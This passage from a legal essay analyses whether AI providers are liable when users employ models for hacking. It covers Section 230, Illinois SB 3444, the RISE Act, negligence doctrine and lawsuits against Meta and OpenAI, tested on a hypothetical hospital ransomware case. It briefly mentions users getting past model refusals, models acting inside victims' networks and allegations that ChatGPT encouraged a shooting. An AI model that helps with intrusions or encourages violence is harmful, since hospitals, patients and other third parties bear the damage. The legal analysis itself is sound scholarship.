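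Section 230 gives no immunity to a company that is "responsible, in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information at issue. One argument is that an AI provider and its user create each reply together, so the provider is partly responsible and loses immunity. The user writes the request, but the provider selects the training data, trains the model, writes its standing instructions and often runs the machines that generate the reply. Law professor Eric Goldman's *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions* (2026) describes a comparable ruling, in which a court applied the phrase to LiveRamp, a data company, and treated it as a creator of the dossiers about individuals in its online marketplace.

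A provider could argue that its model only rearranges what other people have written, as a search engine does when it displays an excerpt, and that the user chose the subject. This argument is plausible when a model repeats a passage from a website word for word, but much less so when the model writes a new program.

Chris Cox and Ron Wyden, who wrote Section 230, agree with the critics. Cox told The Washington Post in 2023 that an immune provider "must not have contributed to the creation or development of the content", and Wyden took the same position, according to Reason. Their later remarks do not bind the courts, but they match the statute's text. The same year, Senator Josh Hawley proposed a bill to expressly exclude generative AI from Section 230, according to Fortune (2025). Congress did not pass it.

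In March 2026 Richard Seeborg, a federal judge in California, ruled on whether Section 230 protected Meta in two cases about Facebook advertisements that scammers had used to lure people into buying Chinese penny stocks. In *Bouck v. Meta*, the victims alleged that Meta's AI advertising tool had generated some of the false text and images. Seeborg refused to dismiss the case, reasoning that although the scammers had inspired the language, it was "still the creation of Meta". In *Suddeth v. Meta*, decided the same day, the victims complained that Meta's algorithms had spread the advertisements. Seeborg dismissed that case because the scammers alone had chosen what the advertisements said. Goldman's *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026) suggests reading *Bouck* to mean that Section 230 does not protect new text from a model but may still protect text that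 the model copies.

*Bouck* could help a hacking victim. A scammer who told Meta's tool to promise huge weekly returns would get finished advertisements, much as a criminal who describes a task to a coding model gets a finished program. But the judge had to assume that the scam victims' allegations were true, and they lost in June anyway. Their argument that Meta had helped write the false statements turned the case into one about securities fraud, which a federal statute barred them from bringing under state law.

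Other cases suggest the same conclusion but do not settle the question. Families have sued the chatbot company Character.AI over harm to children, and in the case that Fortune discussed, the company had not claimed Section 230 as a defense. In March 2026, three teenagers from Tennessee sued Elon Musk's xAI, alleging that its Grok chatbot had turned their photos into sexual images. *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits of Section 230* (Miller, 2026) reported that the suit could test how far the immunity extends. An article in the Daily Journal stated that, when it was written, no court had explicitly extended Section 230 to the output of generative AI.

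Early dismissal, the benefit that Masnick values most, is also becoming harder to get. Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026) summarizes the two lawyers' view that courts have become more reluctant to apply the immunity at that stage in generative AI cases. In July 2026, Google failed to get a suit by the conservative activist Robby Starbuck over false statements by its AI dismissed, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026).

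In August, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held in *California v. Meta* that Section 230 is a defense to liability, not an immunity from suit. A company that loses an early motion under Section 230 therefore cannot appeal immediately and may have to litigate the rest of the case first. In *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms*, Cope (2026) objected on behalf of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, that the ruling will hurt small services as well as large ones.

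A hospital could also argue that its claim falls outside Section 230, which applies to claims that treat a company as a publisher or speaker. The hospital's complaint is that the ransomware ran, not that somebody read its code. The provider is even harder to describe as a publisher if the model itself operated inside the hospital's network, as Claude did inside the extortion victims' networks in 2025.

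Section 512 does not protect the provider either. It covers only copyright claims, and its storage rules apply to material that a user chose to store, not to replies that the company's own software composed.

In Europe, Article 6 of the Digital Services Act covers information provided by a user, which describes prompts and uploaded files better than the model's answers. The EU's Court of Justice does not appear to have decided whether the article protects a chatbot's output. In 2026, the regional court in Munich considered a related case, in which Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, had falsely linked two publishers to scams. The court issued a temporary injunction and treated the summaries as Google's own content, according to a report on Techdirt's *liability* page. This was a German court's preliminary ruling on false statements, so it does not settle how the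 Digital Services Act applies to chatbots. If other courts adopt its reasoning under the Act, providers may lose the protection of both Article 6 and Article 8 for what their models write, which would leave governments freer to require monitoring.

### Illinois SB 3444

Because the existing safe harbors fit models so badly, some legislators have proposed new ones. The *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (SB 3444), which went before the Illinois General Assembly in February 2026, would protect developers of frontier models, defined as those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations or at a computing cost above $100 million. A small company could not afford to train such a model, so the argument about sparing small firms the cost of lawsuits does little to support this bill.

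The protection applies only to a "critical harm", meaning the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in damage to property rights. The model must also have caused or materially enabled the harm, either through the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or through its own conduct "with no meaningful human intervention" that would be a crime if a person did it. Such conduct could include a cyberattack. Ordinary law would still govern smaller harms, so a developer could be liable for those but immune from liability for a catastrophe. A supporter of the protection could reply that catastrophic claims are the ones that bankrupt companies and that insurers refuse to cover.

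To qualify, a developer must publish a safety and security protocol on its website, and a transparency report when it releases the model. The protocol has to summarize:

- how the developer tests for critical harms, and what it may do if the results cross its thresholds
- its safeguards, and how it checks that they work
- whether and how outsiders help to assess the risks
- how it protects unreleased models from theft or tampering
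- how it will monitor a model that it runs itself, and respond to harm
- when a model presents enough new risk to need further assessment

The transparency report summarizes the test results and what the developer did about any risks. The developer may redact both documents to protect security, trade secrets and proprietary information. It can skip the documents if it foresees no material difference between the new model and one it has already evaluated in a similar way. A developer with a similar protocol can also qualify by agreeing to follow the EU's requirements for AI models or by giving a US federal agency access to its models for testing.

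A developer loses protection if it causes the harm intentionally or recklessly, fails to publish a required document, or does not follow its protocol "prior to the release" of the model. The last condition covers only what the developer does before release, but cyber misuse happens afterward. A developer could publish a plan for monitoring its users, cut the monitoring team a month after launch, and keep its immunity unless a court found that it had recklessly caused the harm by making the cut.

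OpenAI backed the bill and Anthropic opposed it. In Munis's *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (2026), Anthropic's Cesar Fernandez called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card". An OpenAI spokesperson had told Wired that the approach would reduce the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology. But in written testimony to the Illinois Senate in May 2026, OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer said, "we do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444". She said the company had testified for the bill because it would help align state rules with emerging national standards, and had not commented on the safe harbor.

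That explanation is hard to accept. Under the bill, developers have to publish only if they want immunity, so without the safe harbor there would be almost nothing left to support. Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?*, which first reported the testimony, also noted that the sponsor had called the bill "an initiative of OpenAI".

SB 3444 has not become law. The legislature's record, *SB3444* (2026), shows no vote on it. The last action listed, on May 22, 2026, sent the bill back to the Senate's Assignments Committee after three extensions of its deadline.

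### The RISE Act

Lummis introduced the federal *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025*, or RISE Act, in June 2025. The bill sets no minimum level of harm and would make developers immune from civil liability for a model's errors, but only when a "learned professional" uses the model to provide services to a client. Such a professional must have a license, certificate or other authorization from a federal or state authority and owe the client a duty of care. Doctors and lawyers, for example, would qualify, and they would remain responsible for the advice they give.

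This definition leaves most cyber misuse outside the bill. A ransomware gang has no license, and its victim is not its client. Working ransomware is also not an "error" in any natural sense, because the bill defines errors mainly as false, misleading or incomplete outputs and failures to perform a task, and the model produced what the gang requested. Even an honest security tester may not qualify, because the usual certificates in that field come from private organizations. The bill could matter if a licensed engineer used a model to design a client's software and the model left a security hole in it, but the problem would then be faulty work rather than misuse by the engineer.

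In return for immunity, the developer must disclose more than SB 3444 would require. It must publish a model card, which describes the model's training data, test results, intended uses and limits, and a model specification, which includes the standing instructions that shape the model's behavior. It may redact the specification only to protect trade secrets unrelated to safety, and must justify each redaction in writing. It must also tell professionals about the model's known failures.

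The developer has 30 days to update these documents after releasing a new version or discovering a significant new failure. Under the bill's text, a developer who misses the deadline loses protection only if the missed update causes a later harm, although VentureBeat (2025) reported that missing the deadline is enough. The shield never covers reckless or willful misconduct.

The American Institute of Physics' tracking page for the bill, *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025* (2025), lists no cosponsors and no action since the bill was introduced. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

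### Whether a published plan is a fair price for immunity

Both bills would protect developers from lawsuits in exchange for disclosing information to the public. Disclosure has some value because outside experts can criticize a published plan and customers can compare it with a competitor's. A company that has publicly promised to test for a danger will also find it harder to explain why it failed to do so.

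SB 3444 requires too little of developers in exchange. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who has worked with legislators on bills that would increase developers' liability, told Munis that the bill pairs "a very weak requirement" with nearly total protection from liability for extreme events. Anat Lior objected to the requirement of intent or recklessness because, she said, a defendant's state of mind typically doesn't matter for highly dangerous activities. Whether AI development belongs in that category is open to dispute, but her criticism holds even if it doesn't, because a victim need not prove recklessness under ordinary negligence law.

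The bill also does not provide for anyone to check the protocol's quality. A developer could qualify by publishing a plan for weak tests and carrying it out as written. The developer also initially decides what to redact.

On July 6, 2026, Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, a competing bill that both Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed. It requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, according to JURIST's *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks* (2026), and to undergo independent audits every year, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law* (2026). SB 3444 now looks like a worse trade, because it would give developers immunity largely for doing what the law already requires.

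The RISE Act offers protection on better terms, because a developer can lose it over an omission that contributed to the harm. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that advised Lummis's office on the draft, tentatively endorsed it but wrote on X that a company could keep its specifications secret by accepting liability instead, that 30 days might be too long in a crisis, and that companies might redact too much. VentureBeat points out, though, that a list of known failures also helps attackers, and a detailed public account of how a provider detects hacking would do the same. An independent auditor could examine those details without publishing them. A legislature that wanted to offer immunity could therefore make it conditional on audited monitoring throughout a model's life, and withdraw the immunity when a failure to monitor contributed to an attack.

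### The hospital case under a safe harbor

Section 230 would probably not protect the provider in the hospital case, because its model helped to write the ransomware. But if Congress passed a similar statute that treated everything a model writes as the user's own content, the provider would defeat the hospital's and the patient's claims in versions A, B and C. Even if the reviewer in version B had read a ransom note addressed to the hospital and done nothing, the provider would be immune, as AOL was after the hoax victim complained. Federal prosecutors could still bring charges. The provider could close suspicious accounts without fear of being sued by their owners, and would face no damages for leaving them open.

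A notice rule modeled on Section 512 or Article 6 would treat the versions differently. In version A, nobody had warned the provider and its monitoring had flagged nothing, so it would normally keep its protection. The plaintiffs might cite Judge Seeborg's opinion in *Bouck*. Meta had argued that software, not people, reviewed the scam advertisements, and he replied that giving the first check to a program did not allow Meta to claim ignorance. Goldman criticizes him for not considering more carefully when a machine "knows" something. If other judges agreed with Seeborg, a provider whose software processed an openly criminal request could have trouble denying knowledge of it, even if the software did not flag it.

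In version B, protection would depend on what the flag showed. A network scan is not obviously illegal, so the provider could leave the account open while it investigated. A ransom note would make the crime apparent, and the provider would lose its protection if it did not act quickly. Even then, the plaintiffs would have to prove a claim under ordinary tort law. In version C, the user said it had permission, which would make the work lawful if true. The provider would probably keep its protection unless other facts exposed the lie, and a notice rule would not require it to ask for proof.

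Timing is a bigger problem for such a rule. A film studio can report an illegal copy while it is still online, but a hospital usually learns of a ransomware attack when its screens lock, and it cannot tell which AI account the attackers used, if any. Its notice would come too late to prevent the $20 million loss, though it might help protect the gang's next target. Earlier warnings would have to come from security companies, the police or other AI providers.

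The RISE Act would not affect the case, since the gang is not a licensed professional serving a client. SB 3444 would not apply either. The hospital's $20 million loss is 2 percent of the bill's $1 billion threshold, and some of it may be lost income, which a court might not count as damage to property rights. One patient was injured, while the bill requires 100. The attack also fails the bill's condition about human intervention, because people directed it. The plaintiffs could still sue under ordinary law. In version C, they could argue that the provider was careless not to check the user's story.

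Losses would reach $1 billion only if the gang hit 50 such hospitals, and the bill does not specify whether losses from separate break-ins count together. Even then, the provider would have no immunity if the gang had chosen the targets and approved the main steps, as the state-sponsored group did in the 2025 espionage campaign. But if the gang had given an agent one instruction and left it to attack all 50 on its own, a court might find no meaningful human intervention. The provider would then be immune if it had published its documents and followed its protocol before release. It would owe the hospitals nothing for merely failing to check the gang's story, even though the same mistake could have made it liable to a single hospital for $20 million.

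## Liability for failing to take reasonable care

Negligence law determines whether the provider is liable to that single hospital for failing to check the gang's story. The hospital would have to show that the provider owed it a duty to take reasonable care, that the provider breached that duty, that the breach caused the hospital's loss, and that courts compensate losses of that kind. Each of these is harder to prove when a criminal user, rather than the provider, carried out the attack.

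### The case for negligence as the main rule

Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, defends negligence as the main source of liability for developers of general-purpose models in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Ramakrishnan points out that negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to these companies under existing American law. Most scholars of AI liability want a stricter standard, but much of their work predates general-purpose models and deals with narrow systems such as self-driving cars. The maker of a driving system can foresee most of the ways it might hurt someone, but the developer of a general-purpose model can't, and will therefore have trouble insuring against those harms.

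Under negligence law, the more dangerous a model is, the more care its provider must take. A model that can attack critical infrastructure on its own calls for more caution, and a better reason for releasing it, than one that finds flaws in sophisticated code. A model that only spots mistakes in simple programs calls for even less caution. The duty also covers risks that arise without any sale, such as a thief copying a model's files from a badly protected server.

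Ramakrishnan puts more weight on the benefits a model brings to people who never pay for it. If a technician uses a model to fix a flaw in widely used software, millions of people are safer, but the provider collects only one subscription fee. A provider that had to pay for every harm while earning only part of the benefit would hold back useful functions. If a user who probably has an innocent purpose asks for code that could injure someone, a provider that must pay for any injury has a strong reason to refuse. Under negligence, it pays only if supplying the code was unjustified. Ramakrishnan also imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a novice learns to break into a cryptocurrency wallet, and thinks virtually no court would hold the developer liable just for releasing it.

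Ramakrishnan calls the view that developers should never be liable for misuse indefensible, both as law and as policy, but explicitly leaves open how far that liability should go. Judges may need to narrow the duty, or dismiss many claims early, to protect useful models. The article is therefore more useful as an argument for choosing negligence over strict liability than as a guide to deciding the hospital's case. Ramakrishnan does not think lawsuits are enough and also calls for regulation, partly because the fear of being sued can discourage a company from investigating its own risks.

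### A duty toward strangers

In most American states, anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm has a duty to take reasonable care. But people generally have no duty to protect a stranger from someone else's crime. Whether the provider had a duty therefore depends largely on how a court describes what it did. The provider will say that it merely failed to stop one of its customers. The hospital will say that the provider supplied the model, which then helped carry out the break-in from the provider's own machines. The hospital's description is more accurate if a hosted model carried out most of the break-in, but the provider's is more accurate if the model only explained a concept that the attacker applied elsewhere.

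A judge can also rule, for reasons of public policy, that a defendant had no duty even though it created the risk. Ramakrishnan gives the example of car dealers, who have no duty to check whether their customers have valid licenses. In *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), New York's highest court held that gun manufacturers owed no duty to people shot with illegally obtained handguns, partly because the link between the companies and the shootings was so remote. California courts consider, among other things, how foreseeable the harm was and how much a duty would burden the community.

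Some courts, however, have recognized a duty of care when the item was very dangerous. After a man died in the anthrax mailings of 2001, the Florida Supreme Court held in *United States v. Stevens* (2008) that a laboratory holding anthrax had a duty to guard against theft and criminal misuse. General-purpose models are much more useful to the public than anthrax, though some are also much more useful to criminals than a car is. Even if a provider could not tell which customers would use its model for hacking, it will find it hard to argue that the hacking was unforeseeable, because AI companies publish reports on criminals who use their models this way.

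No court appears to have ruled on whether a provider owes a duty of care to the victim of a user's hacking. Ramakrishnan lists early tort suits against AI developers, but most are about suicides and other harm linked to chatbots, and none is about hacking.

### What reasonable care would require

Under California's standard jury instruction, jurors decide how a reasonably careful person would have acted in the defendant's situation. Judge Learned Hand offered a more exact test in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A defendant is careless if B < P × L, where B is the burden of a precaution, P is the probability of the harm the precaution would prevent, and L is the size of the loss.

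Suppose asking security testers for proof of authorization would cost a provider $1 million a year, including the value of the legitimate work it delayed. If the check cut the yearly chance of a $20 million attack from 10 percent to 2 percent, it would save an average of 0.08 × $20 million, or $1.6 million, a year, so skipping it would be careless. If it cut the chance only to 7 percent, it would save $600,000 and the provider could reasonably skip it. Jurors rarely see figures this precise, but lawyers on both sides argue about the same quantities.

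Four kinds of precaution would probably come up in a hacking case:

- Testing. The provider would be expected to find out before release how much the model could help an attacker, and how easily users could get around its refusals.
- Account checks. OpenAI's trusted-access program has offered identity checks for high-risk security work since February 2026, which shows that they are feasible.
- Monitoring. A jury could compare the provider's system with those of its competitors, and ask what the provider did about gaps that its own staff had reported.
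- Response time. A provider that left a confirmed attacker's account open throughout its investigation would have more to explain than Anthropic, which banned accounts as it found them in the 2025 espionage campaign.

Releasing a model can itself be careless. In *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), in which a cricket ball hit a woman outside the ground, the British judge Lord Reid said that if a club could not play on a ground without creating a substantial risk, it should not play there at all. Ramakrishnan uses the case to argue that a developer cannot excuse a dangerous release by saying that nobody knew how to make the model safer, because it could have waited or released the model in stages. Anthropic staged the release of one model that was unusually good at hacking, giving it first to selected users such as those who look after critical infrastructure.

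To determine the standard of care, a court would usually start with industry custom, but custom is not conclusive. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an appeals court held the owner of two tugs liable for cargo lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive the forecast, although most of the industry did not supply radios either. An AI provider could likewise be careless while doing what all its competitors do. The court could also consider the provider's published safety policy, its promises to governments, and state laws that require large developers to describe their precautions. Expert witnesses would explain this evidence to the jury, but Ramakrishnan warns that plaintiffs may struggle to find them. Many of the people who understand these systems have worked for the leading laboratories, hold shares in them, or need their cooperation to do research.

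The fact that a user got past a safeguard does not prove that the provider was careless. Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests models for the government, reported in December 2025 that it had found weaknesses in every system it examined. If every provider's defenses can fail, a plaintiff has to show why this provider's failure was worse than what careful companies tolerate.

Ramakrishnan would let a jury infer, without further proof, that the developer was careless when a model clearly malfunctions, for example by doing something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. The proposal suits cases where a model defrauds a customer without being instructed to. It might not help a hacking victim, particularly when the user lied about having permission, because a human tester who believed the same lie would not have committed a crime.

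### Causation when a criminal intervenes

A defendant's conduct is a factual cause of harm if the harm would not have happened without it. A hacking victim's claim therefore depends on whether the attackers would have succeeded without the model, and also on whether they would have succeeded if the provider had taken the precaution it carelessly left out. A provider might admit that its model wrote the ransomware and that its testing was poor, and still win because better testing would not have uncovered the problem.

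The provider's logs can help answer the first question, since they record what the model did for the account. Victims of an attack through an open-weight model have no such records and may never learn which model the attackers used. Ramakrishnan points out that a developer can therefore make itself harder to sue by choosing the riskier form of release. Under negligence, at least, that choice can count against the developer.

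Gabriel Weil, the critic of SB 3444, raises an objection about the second question. Nobody can trace an output back through a model's inner workings to a test the developer skipped, so Weil expects plaintiffs to lose cases they deserve to win. Ramakrishnan replies that courts have often relaxed the burden of proof in such situations. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a woman developed a fatal lung disease after doctors prescribed twice the maximum dose of a drug, and nobody could prove that the excess, rather than the drug itself, caused the disease. Judge Guido Calabresi held that if an act is careless because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident happens, a jury may conclude that the carelessness caused it. Ramakrishnan concedes that this version of the rule is unusually favorable to plaintiffs. Other courts are more lenient on causation mainly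 when the evidence of carelessness is strong, so a victim with a weak case on breach should not count on leniency.

An attacker's crime does not automatically break the chain of causation between a provider's carelessness and the harm. Under the Restatement of Torts, a third person's crime does not protect a defendant from liability if the likelihood of that crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless. A provider that turned off its monitoring for hacking, for example, could not escape liability merely because a hacker committed the attack.

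### Purely financial loss

Courts seldom compensate people for pure economic loss, which is money they lose without being injured or having their own property damaged. In *Robins Dry Dock v. Flint* (1927), a dock company damaged a ship's propeller, and the US Supreme Court denied compensation to the businesses that had chartered the ship and could not use it during the repairs. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), New York's highest court rejected a negligence claim by a lender that had relied on a careless audit. Courts mainly worry that one mistake can cost a very large number of people money, as can a cyberattack that takes a payment system offline for a day.

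There are exceptions. Plaintiffs can usually recover money lost because of property damage, so a factory whose machines are wrecked can often claim its lost profits as well. A special relationship between the parties, such as a contract or advice that the defendant invited the plaintiff to rely on, can also create a duty, but most hacking victims have no relationship with the provider.

It is uncertain whether ransomware damages property. Courts have disagreed in disputes over insurance policies that cover physical loss. In 2020 a federal judge in Maryland held that an embroidery business had suffered a physical loss when ransomware destroyed its data and slowed its computers. In 2022 Ohio's Supreme Court held that a billing company had not, because software has no physical existence. These cases depended on the wording of contracts, but a provider's lawyers would use the Ohio court's reasoning.

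Plaintiffs have done better in some data theft cases. In *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018), criminals stole the personal data of about 62,000 employees of a Pennsylvania hospital company and used it to file false tax returns. The state's Supreme Court let the employees sue the company for their financial losses because the company had a duty, independent of any contract, to protect data that it required them to hand over. The decision helps people sue a business that lost their data, but it is much less useful to a business that wants to sue the maker of the tools used to steal it.

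Ramakrishnan would fill part of this gap. Suppose a malfunctioning model repeatedly enters a company's database without damaging anything, and the company spends heavily on investigating. Tort law currently gives the company no remedy, so he suggests that courts create a new duty modeled on the federal hacking statute. But this duty would cover models that misbehave on their own. When a model helps someone commit fraud, he would allow claims against the developer only rarely. He compares the developer to a programming teacher, who should face a lawsuit only after having a strong and specific reason to suspect a student. A flag on a particular account could be such a reason. In a 2023 case that he cites, New York's highest court allowed a claim for financial loss against an investment bank whose employee had defrauded outsiders, stressing that the bank knew or should have known about the risk.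 That case is only partly comparable, because an AI provider's user is a customer rather than an employee.

### The nearest cases so far

Three sets of suits against OpenAI over violence raise the same questions about duty and warning signs. OpenAI faces many other suits as well. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) counted eight new suits by state attorneys general and five by private plaintiffs in one week of October. The plaintiffs' claims about what OpenAI knew and did are still allegations, not court findings.

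The stalking case, *Doe v. OpenAI*, is the most like version B of the hospital case. Edelson, the plaintiff's law firm, says her former boyfriend used ChatGPT to write threatening messages and fake psychological reports about her. According to the complaint, OpenAI's systems flagged his account for content about "Mass Casualty Weapons" and shut it down, and a human safety reviewer then restored it. The plaintiff submitted an abuse report naming him, and OpenAI allegedly promised "appropriate action" but never followed up. He was later charged with four felonies, found incompetent to stand trial and committed to a mental health facility. The firm's account gives only the plaintiff's side and reports no ruling. If the allegations are true, OpenAI had two warnings about the same user, one of which identified the person in danger. But the weapons flag didn't concern stalking, so OpenAI could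 argue that it gave the reviewer no reason to expect what followed.

The Tumbler Ridge suits follow a school shooting in British Columbia on February 10, 2026, in which Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people and then herself. The complaints, as Edelson describes them, allege that OpenAI's systems flagged her account for violent content months before the shooting. About 12 employees allegedly saw an imminent risk of serious harm, but the company's leaders overruled them. OpenAI banned the account but did not tell the police, and she allegedly opened another.

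Victims and their families accuse OpenAI of negligence and of aiding and abetting the shooter. The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026) reported 30 more suits by witnesses in September, after mediation failed. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, said OpenAI had walked away from the talks. The province has since become a plaintiff. OpenAI initially argued that the cases belonged in British Columbia, according to Proctor's *OpenAI asks California court to dismiss lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

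On December 7, 2026, OpenAI asked federal courts to dismiss the Tumbler Ridge suits, arguing that it had no legal duty to alert the police. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) reports that the company denied having the "special duty to warn" that a psychotherapist has when a patient threatens an identifiable person. That duty comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents* (1976), in which a patient told a university therapist that he planned to kill a young woman and later killed her. OpenAI also says that ChatGPT refused the shooter's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. Those numbers may help show that the model was designed carefully, but they also suggest that the software had more than 1,800 chances to detect a problem. Days before the motion, a judge refused to keep the conversations sealed, apart from narrow redactions,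 so the public will be able to check some of each side's account.

The third group of suits concerns the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI's motion to dismiss one of them also relies on the lack of a duty to warn. Law360's summary of that suit describes an allegation that ChatGPT encouraged the attack but mentions no internal flag or decision by staff, which makes the suit look more like version A. *Survivor of FSU shooting files lawsuit against Open AI* (Cross, 2026) reports that Reese Gourley filed another suit in August 2026. No ruling on OpenAI's duty has been reported in either suit.

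### The free-speech defense

The First Amendment is also at issue in the Florida State University litigation. One victim's widow told the court that OpenAI cannot use it to shield its conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. The defense treats a chatbot's answers as speech, or as information that users have a right to receive. American courts rarely hold speakers liable for what their listeners do, and publishers of violent films and games have won many cases on this ground.

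The First Amendment is not an absolute defense. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), a federal appeals court let the families of three murder victims sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers. The publisher had conceded, for purposes of the motion, that it intended to help criminals, a concession no mainstream AI provider would make. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida was not prepared, at an early stage of a suit over a teenager's suicide, to treat the output of Character.AI's chatbot as speech. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so an appeals court is unlikely to review that decision.

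The free-speech defense should be weaker in a hacking case. A federal appeals court held in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) that computer code is speech but that the government may regulate what the code does. As with Section 230, the hospital is suing over what the ransomware did, not what it expressed. A provider would have a stronger defense if its model had only explained in general terms how a type of attack works.

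### How jurors might divide the fault

If a case gets past these defenses, a jury may have to divide the fault between the provider, the user and the victim. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied how people do this when some of them would rather blame the AI. In the study, 199 Americans recruited online each considered two of four invented cases: a fake kidnapping with a cloned voice, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and a loss of business data. Participants first divided the fault among the victim, the company that offered the AI system, its user and the system itself. They then divided it again after being told that the system was not a legal person and could not be at fault.

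Among the 190 participants who passed the attention checks in both cases, 36 percent initially blamed the AI system in at least one. When the system was removed, participants shifted some of its share to the victim, the user or both, rather than all of it to the company, in 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI (73 percent). Part of this shift is arithmetic, since the remaining shares have to grow to total 100 percent. After the researchers allowed for that, participants still moved extra blame onto the victim or the user in 27 percent of the answers.

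In the last stage, the researchers explained different rules for calculating damages based on fault, with a calculator that showed what each party would pay. Some of these rules have a threshold at which the victim's compensation changes sharply. In a few states, for example, a victim who is even slightly at fault gets nothing. The researchers wanted to know whether people would change their findings to get the victim past a threshold. Only 10 of 258 answers crossed one, compared with 3 of 131 in the control group, and none of the four rules had a statistically significant effect by itself. Pooling the rules gave a small shift of 3.9 percentage points in the victim's favor. Several of the people who crossed a threshold justified it with a new argument about the facts and did not mention the money.

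Nguyen and colleagues tested accidents rather than crimes, and their participants never heard lawyers argue or discussed a verdict with other jurors. A ransomware gang would probably attract much more of the blame than a careless user did. Still, the data-loss case suggests that hospitals could be assigned some of the fault for an attack if they had neglected backups. The victim in that case had ignored two emails recommending backups, and participants assigned him an average of 41 percent of the fault once the AI system was excluded.

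### Hindsight, vague standards and proof

Critics of negligence worry that jurors who know about an attack will think the provider should have foreseen it. Good evidence supports this worry. In a 1995 experiment by Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski, about a quarter of the people who judged a flood risk in advance thought a city should pay for a precaution, but more than half of those who learned that the flood had happened thought the city was negligent for not paying. A provider's logs could strengthen this bias, because a suspicious request that was hard to notice among millions of ordinary ones looks obvious once someone has found it.

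Judges can limit the damage by dismissing weak claims before trial, as Ramakrishnan suggests, and by making plaintiffs show how many innocent accounts the same alarm would have flagged. I think any fair trial of version A needs the second step, though providers would have to keep and disclose their error rates.

The vagueness of the standard is a more serious problem. A company that has to guess what a jury will expect may refuse to help with legitimate security work, which is the outcome Ramakrishnan wants to avoid. Supporters of a negligence standard reply that doctors, engineers and carmakers live with the same uncertainty, and that a fixed list of precautions would soon be out of date. The comparison with doctors is imperfect because AI companies have had only a few years to develop accepted practices, far less time than medicine has had. Until courts have decided more cases, legislatures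 or standards bodies could reduce the uncertainty by describing minimum precautions, while leaving courts free to require more in unusual circumstances.

The difficulty of proving that the model made a difference helps the provider. A skilled gang might have broken in without it or used a different model. Relaxing the burden of proof, as in *Zuchowicz*, helps deserving victims but also makes some providers pay for attacks they could not have prevented. Relaxing it is easier to defend when the provider ignored a clear warning than when the only evidence against the provider is that its monitoring could have been better.

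### The hospital case under negligence

In version A, where the monitoring flagged nothing, the provider would probably win. The patient suffered a bodily injury and the hospital may have suffered property damage, so a court might accept that the provider owed them a duty. The plaintiffs' main obstacle would be proving breach. They would need an expert to identify a method that careful providers already used, and to show that it would have caught this gang without producing more false alarms than reviewers could handle. Their case would be stronger if the provider had cut its monitoring staff or ignored its engineers' warnings about a gap.

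Version B is a much stronger case against the provider, which would have to defend one reviewer's decision about one account rather than a system that handles millions of requests. Leaving the account open after a network scan might still be reasonable, but a jury would have little trouble finding it careless after a ransom note addressed to the hospital. That would be true even if the reviewer misread the note, a mistake that would have protected the provider from liability under the intent rule. The note would also identify the victim, so the hospital would have a better argument than the Tumbler Ridge families that someone should have warned it.

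Whether the reviewer's mistake caused the hospital's loss would depend heavily on timing. If the reviewer saw the note in the morning and the gang locked the hospital's systems that evening, closing the account or calling the hospital might have prevented the loss. If the systems were already locked when the reviewer saw the note, the mistake caused little or none of the loss. The provider would also argue that the gang could have opened another account, as the Tumbler Ridge shooter allegedly did.

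Version C depends on what the provider should have done about the claim of authorization. Identity checks for high-risk security work already exist, so the plaintiffs can show that a check was possible and compare its burden with the danger. Accepting the claim without proof may have been reasonable if the user asked only for help reading a scan report, but it would be hard to defend if the user asked the model to enter a live hospital network.

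The patient must also prove that the delay caused the injury. After a 2020 ransomware attack on a hospital in Düsseldorf, an ambulance had to take a critically ill woman to another city, and she died. German prosecutors investigated the attackers for negligent homicide but concluded they could not show that the delay caused her death.

Suppose the hospital wins in version B, and the jury assigns 50 percent of the fault to the gang, 30 percent to the provider and 20 percent to the hospital for its weak security. In a state where each defendant pays only its own share, the provider owes $6 million of the $20 million loss. Where defendants are jointly liable, the provider must also cover the missing gang's share, for a total of $16 million. The Restatement recommends joint liability when a defendant carelessly failed to protect someone from the specific crime that occurred. In the few states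 where any fault by the victim defeats a claim, the hospital gets nothing. The hospital may also get nothing if the judge treats the $20 million as purely financial loss, but the patient can still recover for the injury.

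## Treating an AI model as a product that can be defective

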